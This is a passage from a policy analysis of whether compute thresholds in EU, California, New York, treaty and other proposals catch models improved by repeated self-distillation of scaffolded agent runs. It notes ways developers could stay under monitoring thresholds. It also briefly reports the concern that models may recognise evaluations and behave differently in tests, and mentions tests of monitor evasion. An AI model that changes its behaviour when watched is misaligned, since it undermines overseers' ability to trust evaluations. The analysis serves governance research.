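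The large case stays well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Including generation, the model's total is about 5 percent of that threshold, and the most demanding version of the loop reaches a quarter of it.

The law applies to a company only if it is also a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute on it. Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then spends 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP on the loop. The result is a frontier model, but on the most natural reading the company is not a frontier developer, because it used less than 1 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold itself. The EU's rules probably wouldn't cover the company either, because it used far less than a third of the original compute.

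Once a company qualifies, further rounds of distillation can create duties even if they don't cross another threshold. The company has to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, the report must include its assessments of catastrophic risk, and its published safety framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. It also has to send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law can therefore apply to repeated distillation inside a leading company, but the company largely decides when another round has changed the model enough to require a new report.

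The legislature expected the definition to become outdated, and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after, taking into account whether outsiders can check who is covered.

An earlier California bill came closer to dealing with scaffolds directly. The first version of SB 1047, in 2024, defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities after training, including giving it access to tools or data or combining it with other software. Developers would have had to allow for such modifications, including those made by others, when deciding whether a model could become dangerous. The definition didn't add a scaffold's computation to the training total. Legislators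 dropped the definition during revisions, and the governor vetoed the final bill.

### New York's clause on distillation

New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws too. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Unusually, it also covered a model distilled from one of those if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

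This avoids having to calculate how much of the teacher's training to assign to the student. The law covers the student because of which model taught it, provided the project is large enough. In the large case, a company using a frontier model as the teacher would have spent about $2.6 million on ten rounds, which is below the law's threshold. Twenty rounds would have exceeded the threshold if generation counted as part of the cost.

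The clause would not have covered self-distillation. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, and in self-distillation the two models are the same size. New York later revised the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the clause may no longer be current law.

### A draft treaty with a limit on each run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, with monitoring starting at 10²² FLOP. These thresholds are much lower than those in the laws, which attach duties to training rather than forbid it.

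The base model in the large case took 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no company could train it under the treaty. If it already existed when the treaty took effect, the loop would be post-training, and the limit on it would be 10²³ FLOP.

One round of weight updates takes 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is legal but subject to monitoring. It is unclear whether generating the data counts as part of the training run. The draft defines a training run as covering only computation that optimises a model's weights, and generating attempts inside a scaffold does not change the weights. If the company generates all its data before training, the generation most naturally falls outside the run. In RL, generation and weight updates alternate within one process, so separating them would be artificial.

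Whether generation counts as training compute doesn't affect the legality of one round of rejection sampling in the large case, because updates and generation together take 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the limit. If only one in 100 attempts succeeds, the round is legal only if generation doesn't count, because generation alone takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP. RL on the original ten million attempts would exceed the limit in a single round whether or not generation counts, because the updates alone take 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

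Adding the rounds together matters more, because ten rounds of updates total 1.5 × 10²³, which is over the limit even with no generation. But the limit applies to a run, and the definition doesn't make clear whether ten rounds, each with new data and perhaps weeks apart, count as one run or ten. A regulator could reasonably treat a planned series as a single computation. The company would reply that each round starts from a finished model and produces another.

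Monitoring would at least let the regulator see the series of training rounds, as long as each round stays above 10²² FLOP. A company could stay below that threshold by training on half a million trajectories at a time instead of a million, which takes 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per round. The treaty's research restrictions and chip checks might still expose such a plan. But for the loop, whether a limit applies per training run or per model matters more than most of the differences over what counts as training.

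### Counting everything behind a model

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much broader count in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). This count works backwards from a model's output through every computation that could have changed it, so training compute includes data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another model produced some of the data, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on back until a human has made a significant change to the input. Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on this total.

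This method counts compute the same way whether the company uses RL or rejection sampling, splits the work into ten rounds or a hundred, or uses someone else's teacher. The large case comes to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with self-distillation, the same as in the EU, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ with a separate teacher that took as much pre-training as the student. The method can greatly increase the total for a small student. The model in *Harness-Zero* took less than 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune, but its total would include all of GPT-5.6 Sol's training, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote or approved every step in its data.

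Totals that include the teacher's training compute do not measure how much a student learned. A student trained on a few hundred of the teacher's runs would have the same amount added to its total as one trained on a million, and the teacher's full compute could be counted again for each of thousands of students. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models as well, so a strict application of this rule would treat almost every new language model as a descendant of several frontier models. The Commission avoids this problem by exempting public synthetic data and parent models, but as a result a student's reported compute can be much lower than the compute used to produce the knowledge it received.

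### The large case under each rule

The table is based on ten rounds of rejection sampling under the original assumptions, with the student as its own teacher. For the EU's test for modifiers, it assumes that another company trained the base model.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Does generation count? | Do rounds add up? | Does a separate teacher's training count? | Does the large case reach it? |
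|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes, unless the data are public | Yes | No | No, 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, modifying another company's model | A third of the original, here 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Probably not, if the original has no systemic risk | Not stated | No | No, at most 6.5 × 10²³ |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned; probably yes in RL | Yes | No | No, at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| New York, as first passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ and $100 million, or $5 million for distillation | Not clear | Not clear | No, but a frontier teacher triggers the lower cost limit | No |
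| Draft treaty, post-training | 10²³ per run | Probably not, if done separately | Not clear | No | Only if the rounds add up |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, 5.2 × 10²⁴ |

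## Would a compute limit miss the growth in capability?

A compute limit would miss some of the growth, mainly in models that start below the limit or that existed before it took effect. It would miss a great deal only if developers could repeat the loop many times at low cost and keep gaining, and nobody has yet shown that they can. The argument that limits fail runs as follows:

1. A scaffold makes a model more capable without any training.
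2. Training can move much of that gain into the weights.
3. This training uses very little computation compared with the threshold.
4. The improved model gains again from a scaffold, so a developer can repeat the process.
5. Capability can therefore keep rising while the counted training compute hardly changes.

### Putting a scaffold's gain in units of training

Scaffolds make models more capable, but to compare that gain with a compute threshold, we have to express it in FLOP. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 percent on a test, and a scaffold raises its score to 55 percent. If a model of the same family would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach 55 percent without the scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain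 is 5. In general, it is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C*′ is the compute needed to reach the same score through training alone.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results. Most of the techniques they examined had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. One technique, LATS, is a scaffold that writes code, tests it and searches through a tree of possible revisions. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain was more than 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

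Those figures are three years old, and the newer ones mostly concern reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, puts their gain at about 10 on science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, although some of the improvement came from letting o1 write longer answers.

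If the loop had a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model in the large case would perform like one pre-trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the EU would count its training compute as 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with a gain of 2.2, the model would match one trained without the loop at the EU's threshold.

This comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, partly because the gains are often narrow. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 20 on factual and arithmetic questions from teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, but found no real gain in translation. More pre-training, by contrast, tends to help with almost everything. The measure also can't be applied to many agent tasks, because a bare model can't do them at all and so there is no *C*′ to find.

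Developers of larger models also use scaffolds and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler advise regulators to base a threshold on what models can do with such improvements. If a regulator does this when the typical gain is fivefold, and the gain later rises to fiftyfold, the threshold will be too high by a factor of 10. Ordinary progress in training methods has a similar effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so an extra tenfold gain equals about two years of such progress.

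### How far can extra computation go?

In February 2025, Ord argued that extra computation at the time of use could make training thresholds unworkable. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggested treating each tenfold increase in computation per task as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much computation per task would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

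The revised version, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), is milder. Ord writes that extra computation "complicates" the use of thresholds but is not necessarily a reason to abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra computation, and the most capable models will probably still be among them.

Ruiloba Portilla checked the claim against benchmark data in August 2026. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Making up for a tenfold difference in training compute therefore took about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2.) If the same rate held over three tenfold steps, making up for a thousandfold difference would take about 3,000 times as many tokens, which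 is even less than Ord assumed.

However, the gains from extra tokens levelled off in every period in the data, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ord's exchange rate therefore looks reasonable for one factor of ten, but there is little reason to trust it for three factors of ten. The point at which extra tokens stop helping has generally risen over time, so the plateau may not keep compute thresholds effective for long.

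### Can the rounds be both cheap and productive?

Training can preserve more of the gain from some scaffolds than from others. As earlier sections showed, working habits transfer well, but large searches transfer only in part. Training on records of tool use also took little compute long before current agents. In 2021, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 records of people using a web browser to answer questions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.01 percent of the compute used for pre-training. Using eight times as many of these records helped more than making the model 13 times as large.

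It is less clear whether the training will stay small. The refactoring project of Ebrahimi and colleagues used about one forty-thousandth of the compute set as the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, needed far more. According to Epoch AI, the RL that raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the draft treaty, the RL took about 6 × 10²³. That would add only a fifth to the total under the EU's rules, but it is six times the treaty's limit for a post-training run.

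The argument also assumes that later rounds will take as little compute as the first, and they probably won't. Successes become rarer as the developer moves on to harder tasks, so generation could take ten times as much compute in the large case. Most published experiments also found smaller gains after the second round. A developer can therefore probably get one substantial improvement with almost no counted compute, but further improvements will take more and more compute. A limit would cover most of that increase only if it counted the compute used for generation.

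The behaviour of the leading developers also suggests that training rounds that use little compute are not enough. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. It could grow that fast only because it started small, but companies would hardly have increased it so much if small amounts had produced the results they wanted.

### Cheaper or more capable?

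The argument conflates two claims that have different consequences for a regulator: that distillation achieves existing results with less compute, and that it improves the best results anyone can get. After one round, the student can do alone roughly what the old model did in its scaffold, and sometimes a little more. This barely changes the best results, but they now take less compute. The best results improve only if the new weights outperform the old ones when each is used in its best available scaffold.

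AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play well without search, and search kept making each new network stronger. The evidence for language models is much more limited. In *Co-Harness*, a second round with a repaired scaffold raised the average score again, so the ceiling rose, but in one version of *JoMoHa*, later rounds made both the model and the whole system worse.

A fall in cost can matter a great deal even if maximum capability stays the same. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasts a human-level system that costs $1 an hour with one that costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would use the first everywhere, while the second might have little effect for some time. When a capability comes from extra computation, users pay for that computation on every task. Distillation replaces much of that recurring cost with a one-time cost. If a scaffolded agent costs $80 per task and a distilled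 model does the same work for $1, a $260,000 round of distillation, as in the large case, pays for itself after about 3,300 tasks.

The lower price would make little difference to someone who wanted a few dangerous answers, such as how to make a biological weapon, because that person could already afford $80 each. It would matter a lot to someone planning a million attempts to break into computers, whose bill would fall from $80 million to $1 million. Distillation also makes stolen or openly published weights more useful. Ord points out that weights are less valuable to a thief if they need a lot of computation on every task to perform well, and distillation reduces that computation.

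Prices are falling quickly anyway. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a different average that leaves out one extreme case. At those rates, an 80-fold saving equals twelve to sixteen months of falling prices. Distillation is probably one of the reasons prices fall, so the two effects overlap.

If distillation only lets a model do with less computation what the original could already do in a scaffold, a regulator who has tested the original in a strong scaffold with plenty of computation would know roughly what the distilled model can do, and would mainly have to prepare for more people using it. If distillation lets the model do more than the original could in its scaffold, the old test results no longer describe what it can do, and a small increase in total compute gives no warning of the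 change. Heim and Koessler recommend testing models with fine-tuning and other improvements applied, and repeating the tests periodically. But their proposal starts with models above the compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a model that was never tested.

### Does compute need to track risk?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Scaffolds and distillation are good evidence for this view because they can change what a model does while adding little or nothing to its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same criticism, citing distillation and extra computation at inference as reasons.

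Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is correlated with how well a model predicts text, which is correlated with its capabilities, which are correlated with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They defend compute only as a first filter, after which testing can show that some of the models it selects are harmless.

That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to the problem here, because nobody looks more closely at the models the filter leaves out. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore also depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold. They predicted in 2024 that improvements after pre-training would not let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower as a safety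 margin.

The prediction has held up reasonably well for any single technique. If each GPT generation took about 100 times as much compute as the last, as Ord estimates, a tenfold gain is about half a generation. It would also just fit within the suggested margin, though that margin protects only regulators who adopted it. Gains from different techniques can also add up, and Davidson and colleagues said that nobody knew how large the combined gain could become.

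Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training compute partly because fine-tuning takes so little, but that reason has become much weaker. The most fine-tuning compute they knew of for a large model was about 14 percent of its pre-training compute, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was already above that.

### Which models would escape?

A model already over a threshold stays over it, however many rounds of the loop its developer runs. The number of such models is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year and still miss some that it should cover.

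Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. If so, disclosure laws will usually cover the first model with a new dangerous ability. They are more likely to miss a smaller company whose model later gains the same ability with less compute. Governments may have had time to prepare by then, but some abilities are no less dangerous in later models.

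The rule mainly misses models that start below the threshold, models that are older than the rule, and models that another company modifies with too little compute to take on the original developer's duties. Many people can afford to work on such models. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, while fine-tuning sometimes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as pre-training.

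Defenders of thresholds can reply that a small model needs a strong teacher, and that strong teachers are themselves regulated. This helps to some extent, because a teacher's known capabilities set a rough upper limit for a student that only imitates it. The student in *Marathoner* did stay below its teacher on every test. But rules that make a teacher's developer report risks don't necessarily stop customers from training on the teacher's output, and self-distillation has no separate teacher to regulate. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that training on another model's output can reduce training compute by up to about ten times. They worry most about cases where the teacher is also below the threshold.

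Another reply is that generating millions of runs takes a lot of chips, which governments can track. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that cloud companies charge by the hour, so they can work out how much computation a customer has used without looking at the customer's data. One round of the large case takes about 130,000 hours on H100 chips, which a cloud company would notice. But generating training data looks much like running an agent for customers, and the paper leaves open how its scheme should treat computation used to run models. Ord adds that developers can spread such work over many smaller data centres more easily than they can spread training.

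Thresholds also do little to reveal progress inside a large company. Ord's second argument is that a developer could repeat amplification and distillation many times before releasing anything. The EU would count that computation, but according to Ord, its oversight begins only when the company puts the model on the European market. Until then, the company could have a much better model than anyone outside realises. California's reporting duty for models used internally reduces this problem.

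Ord also wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory make this kind of loop work for language models. Several experiments in 2026 have completed more than one productive round, but with small models. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether the leading companies run such loops, though the conditions are favourable. Companies increasingly train smaller models on more data, which reduces the compute needed to generate output. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

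### Disclosure laws and a ban

The consequences of missing a model depend on what the threshold is for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, since a company included by mistake mainly faces some unnecessary paperwork. If the threshold misses a model, the government learns about it later than it should have, though the European Commission can still designate the model afterwards. The loop causes these laws to miss more models, but they still give governments information they would not otherwise have.

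*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a measure of risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. The draft treaty's ban uses compute for that purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but that nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. If the compute limit misses even one model, that model might be the superintelligence the treaty is meant to prevent.

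Old models are the treaty's weakest point. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit for new ones. Many of them have published weights, which no government can recall, and the treaty lets people keep running them. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent large changes to these models. But suppose a developer starts with the model in the large case and gets a compute-equivalent gain of 10 from a round that stays within the limit. On the tasks where that gain applies, the result would perform like a model trained with 45 times as much compute as the treaty allows.

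Besides limiting compute, the treaty would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. One round of the large case would take almost a year on 16 chips, so a secret project of that size would be impractical. A small project would still be easy to hide, since the fine-tuning in *Harness-Zero* would take less than an hour on such a cluster. In the monitored facilities, inspectors would begin by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Generating agent runs would count as running an existing model, which is allowed. But the inspectors could examine the data used in any training run above 10²² FLOP, and would presumably recognise a million agent runs in it.

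The treaty also restricts research on better training methods, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods. If training on agent trajectories were not approved, monitored developers could not use the loop even when they were well under the compute limit. The drafters consider such restrictions necessary partly because a method that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference compute would be a major risk to the agreement and might arrive with little warning.

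The treaty is also meant to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades, so even slow improvement would add up. If people got 1.5 times as much out of the same training compute each year as the year before, the gain after ten years would be almost 60-fold. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits in response, but that would not remove the models people had already trained.

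## What could regulators measure besides training compute?

Regulators could test what a model can do each time its developer trains it further, count the computation behind every model that contributed to it, or measure how well it predicts text. They could also regulate companies, research, chips or access to strong models. Testing comes closest to measuring what changes when a model is repeatedly trained on its own scaffolded trajectories, but good tests are hard to make, and a developer can change a model faster than anyone can test it.

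### Counting a model's whole ancestry

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the broadest count, which includes every computation that could have changed a model's output. Failed attempts seem to count, because a run that had come out differently might have passed the verifier and entered the training data. Aguirre exempts trial models that people train and then reject on their own judgment, but filtering attempts with software tests involves no such judgment. The count should therefore cover all the computation in the loop.

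In Aguirre's plan, whoever is responsible for the hardware keeps records of how much computation it performs and reports the total to a government agency, and later also to an international one. Companies also register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster that can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a remote controller to keep running. A developer with 900 chips would avoid that stricter check and could finish a round of the large case in about six days.

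A hardware report gives the number of operations but not which model they were used for. Connecting the two would require a record kept with each model's weights. The record would list the weights the developer started from, the computation used in each round, and the other models that generated or reviewed the data. A company that fine-tunes the model would add its own entry. This would be easy for published weights, since the developer can publish the record with them.

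Data are harder to trace. A company that buys a million agent runs would need the seller's figure for the computation used to generate them, plus the ledger of the model that produced them. People also filter, rewrite and merge these datasets, and after a few resales nobody may know where a given run came from. A regulator could assume that a frontier model produced any undocumented data, which would give sellers a reason to keep records. But a university group with an old dataset of unknown origin would then have to report as much computation as a leading company.

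Aguirre also proposes limiting how fast anyone may run a model, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. This would hardly affect the loop, because generating all ten million attempts in one round of the large case would take about eight minutes at that speed.

Even a perfect record of training compute measures only what went into a model. If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the recorded total falls even though the model is just as dangerous. OpenAI's leaders have proposed measuring the pretrained model itself, which avoids this problem.

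### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The essay proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

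For a text of *T* tokens, log-perplexity is

−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token | the text before it),

which is also called the pretraining loss. It falls as predictions improve. On code that OpenAI had kept out of training, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to about 45 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, a model at 0.80 would reach 0.70 in about eight months.

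The measurement takes little compute, because a model only has to process a fixed text once. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute total does not. But developers take the measurement on the pretrained model, before fine-tuning and RL, so the distillation loop could make an agent far more capable without changing the number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he accepts loss as a good research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

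| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 16 months of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for the best models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. The gap was smaller among three releases of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Limiting loss could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models and more RL, which has its own alignment problems.

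Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit during that period would have missed nearly all of the company's progress. It would catch more today, because pretraining has begun to improve quickly again. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure, and the proposal mentions other measurements, so he and Mowshowitz mainly disagree about how much weight perplexity should carry.

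Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a limit would miss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

capability score = *a* + *b* · (log-perplexity of the base model) + *c* · (release date).

The coefficient *c* is the rate at which scores rise when perplexity stays the same. It was 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a perplexity limit could remove at most about half of the progress. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share that would remain is 35 to 75 percent.

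The real share under a limit could be higher, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money and people into RL and distillation. It could also be lower, because developers of open models often distill from stronger models, which were improving partly through pretraining. A limit that applied to everyone would slow that improvement too.

Developers could also game a perplexity measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a new training objective or an odd mixture of data that happened to make perplexity worse.

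Even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same total log-probability, −22.5, to a short passage. If one company splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem if everyone uses the same test text.

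Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while a limit is in place, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and anyone who stole those methods or broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the limit because it would buy some time and could later grow to include other measures. Their support seems right if a limit on post-trained capability follows soon. Otherwise, the loop would become the obvious place for companies to invest.

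### Testing the model after each round

Capability tests are run on the finished model, so they can detect a gain from the loop even when the loop used little compute. Kaplan proposes replacing the loss limit with a set of measures that includes a capability score taken after RL, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

A test takes little compute. Running the model in the large case once on 500 tasks, at 50,000 tokens each, takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while one round of the loop takes 26,000 times as much. People's time costs more, because someone has to write tasks that the model has not trained on, build a strong scaffold for it, and judge the results that a program can't. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may also require specialists.

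Testing after every weight update would be impossible, because RL updates the weights at every step and a run can have thousands of steps. A regulator therefore has to choose what triggers a test, and some older company frameworks show the options. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities rose unexpectedly.

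The compute triggers would do little to catch the loop, because ten rounds of the large case add only 14 percent to the compute used to make the model. A three-month trigger would catch it, though perhaps after several rounds. OpenAI's trigger depends on already knowing that capabilities have jumped, so the company needs a test that takes few enough resources to run often, and can use the results to decide when to run the more demanding tests.

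That test has to compare each new model with the last fully tested version. Suppose a model solves about half of 500 tasks and gains three points per round. Chance alone can easily produce a six-point difference between two independent results, so a comparison with the previous round would usually miss the gain. After five rounds, the model would be 15 points above the last fully tested version, a difference the test would easily detect.

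The choice of scaffold can also hide a gain, because a scaffold that helped the model before training can hold back a student that has learned its advice, as earlier experiments showed. Testers should try the model with a plain scaffold, the old specialised one, and a new one built around its current mistakes. Someone may also build a better scaffold after the tests, and a trigger based only on training would miss it because the weights don't change.

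Testing is also becoming less reliable for the strongest models. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which could make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, further improvement barely changes its score. A regulator would need a steady supply of harder tasks, as the developer does to keep the loop going.

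### Rules for companies instead of models

A regulator could impose duties on any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. California already uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. A rule based on total research spending would go further and cover companies whose models all stay under the compute threshold. It would also count spending on generating trajectories, discarded runs and the search for better scaffolds.

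Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things such a company could report: how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computation among uses. The division of computation could show a shift from pretraining towards generating agent runs. The share of research done by AI could show that the loop had begun to speed up its own improvement, which no count for a single model would show.

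Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows both the value and a weakness of such access. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That may well be true, but readers can't check how the evidence led to the conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right to the data could read it in full, even if the public could not.

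Company rules can also limit how quickly rounds follow one another. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period in which a company would not use a new frontier-advancing model for its own AI research. With a 30-day wait, a company that used each new model to produce the next one's training data could complete at most twelve rounds a year. This limit holds only if generating training data counts as AI research. Otherwise, the company could start the next round immediately while its researchers waited to use the model for research.

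Company rules would miss small developers. Ten rounds of the large case would cost about $2.6 million in rented chips, far less than any spending threshold meant for frontier companies. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such projects would bring in thousands of ordinary software companies. Company rules therefore work best against a long series of rounds inside a leading laboratory, where regulators learn the least from model thresholds, and do almost nothing about a small group improving published weights.

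### Restricting research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Besides legal bans, the draft treaty relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers to find violations, since a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

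Whether these restrictions cover scaffold engineering depends on how broadly a regulator reads them. The treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting because they don't change the weights. Under that definition, a company could freely improve the scaffold around its bug-fixing agent. But a scaffold that made current models much better at AI research would clearly be an advance towards superintelligence, so the general purpose of the restrictions suggests that they should cover it. A program that searches for better scaffolds automatically, like the one in *WHALE*, is even harder to classify, because it does experimental research but produces ordinary software.

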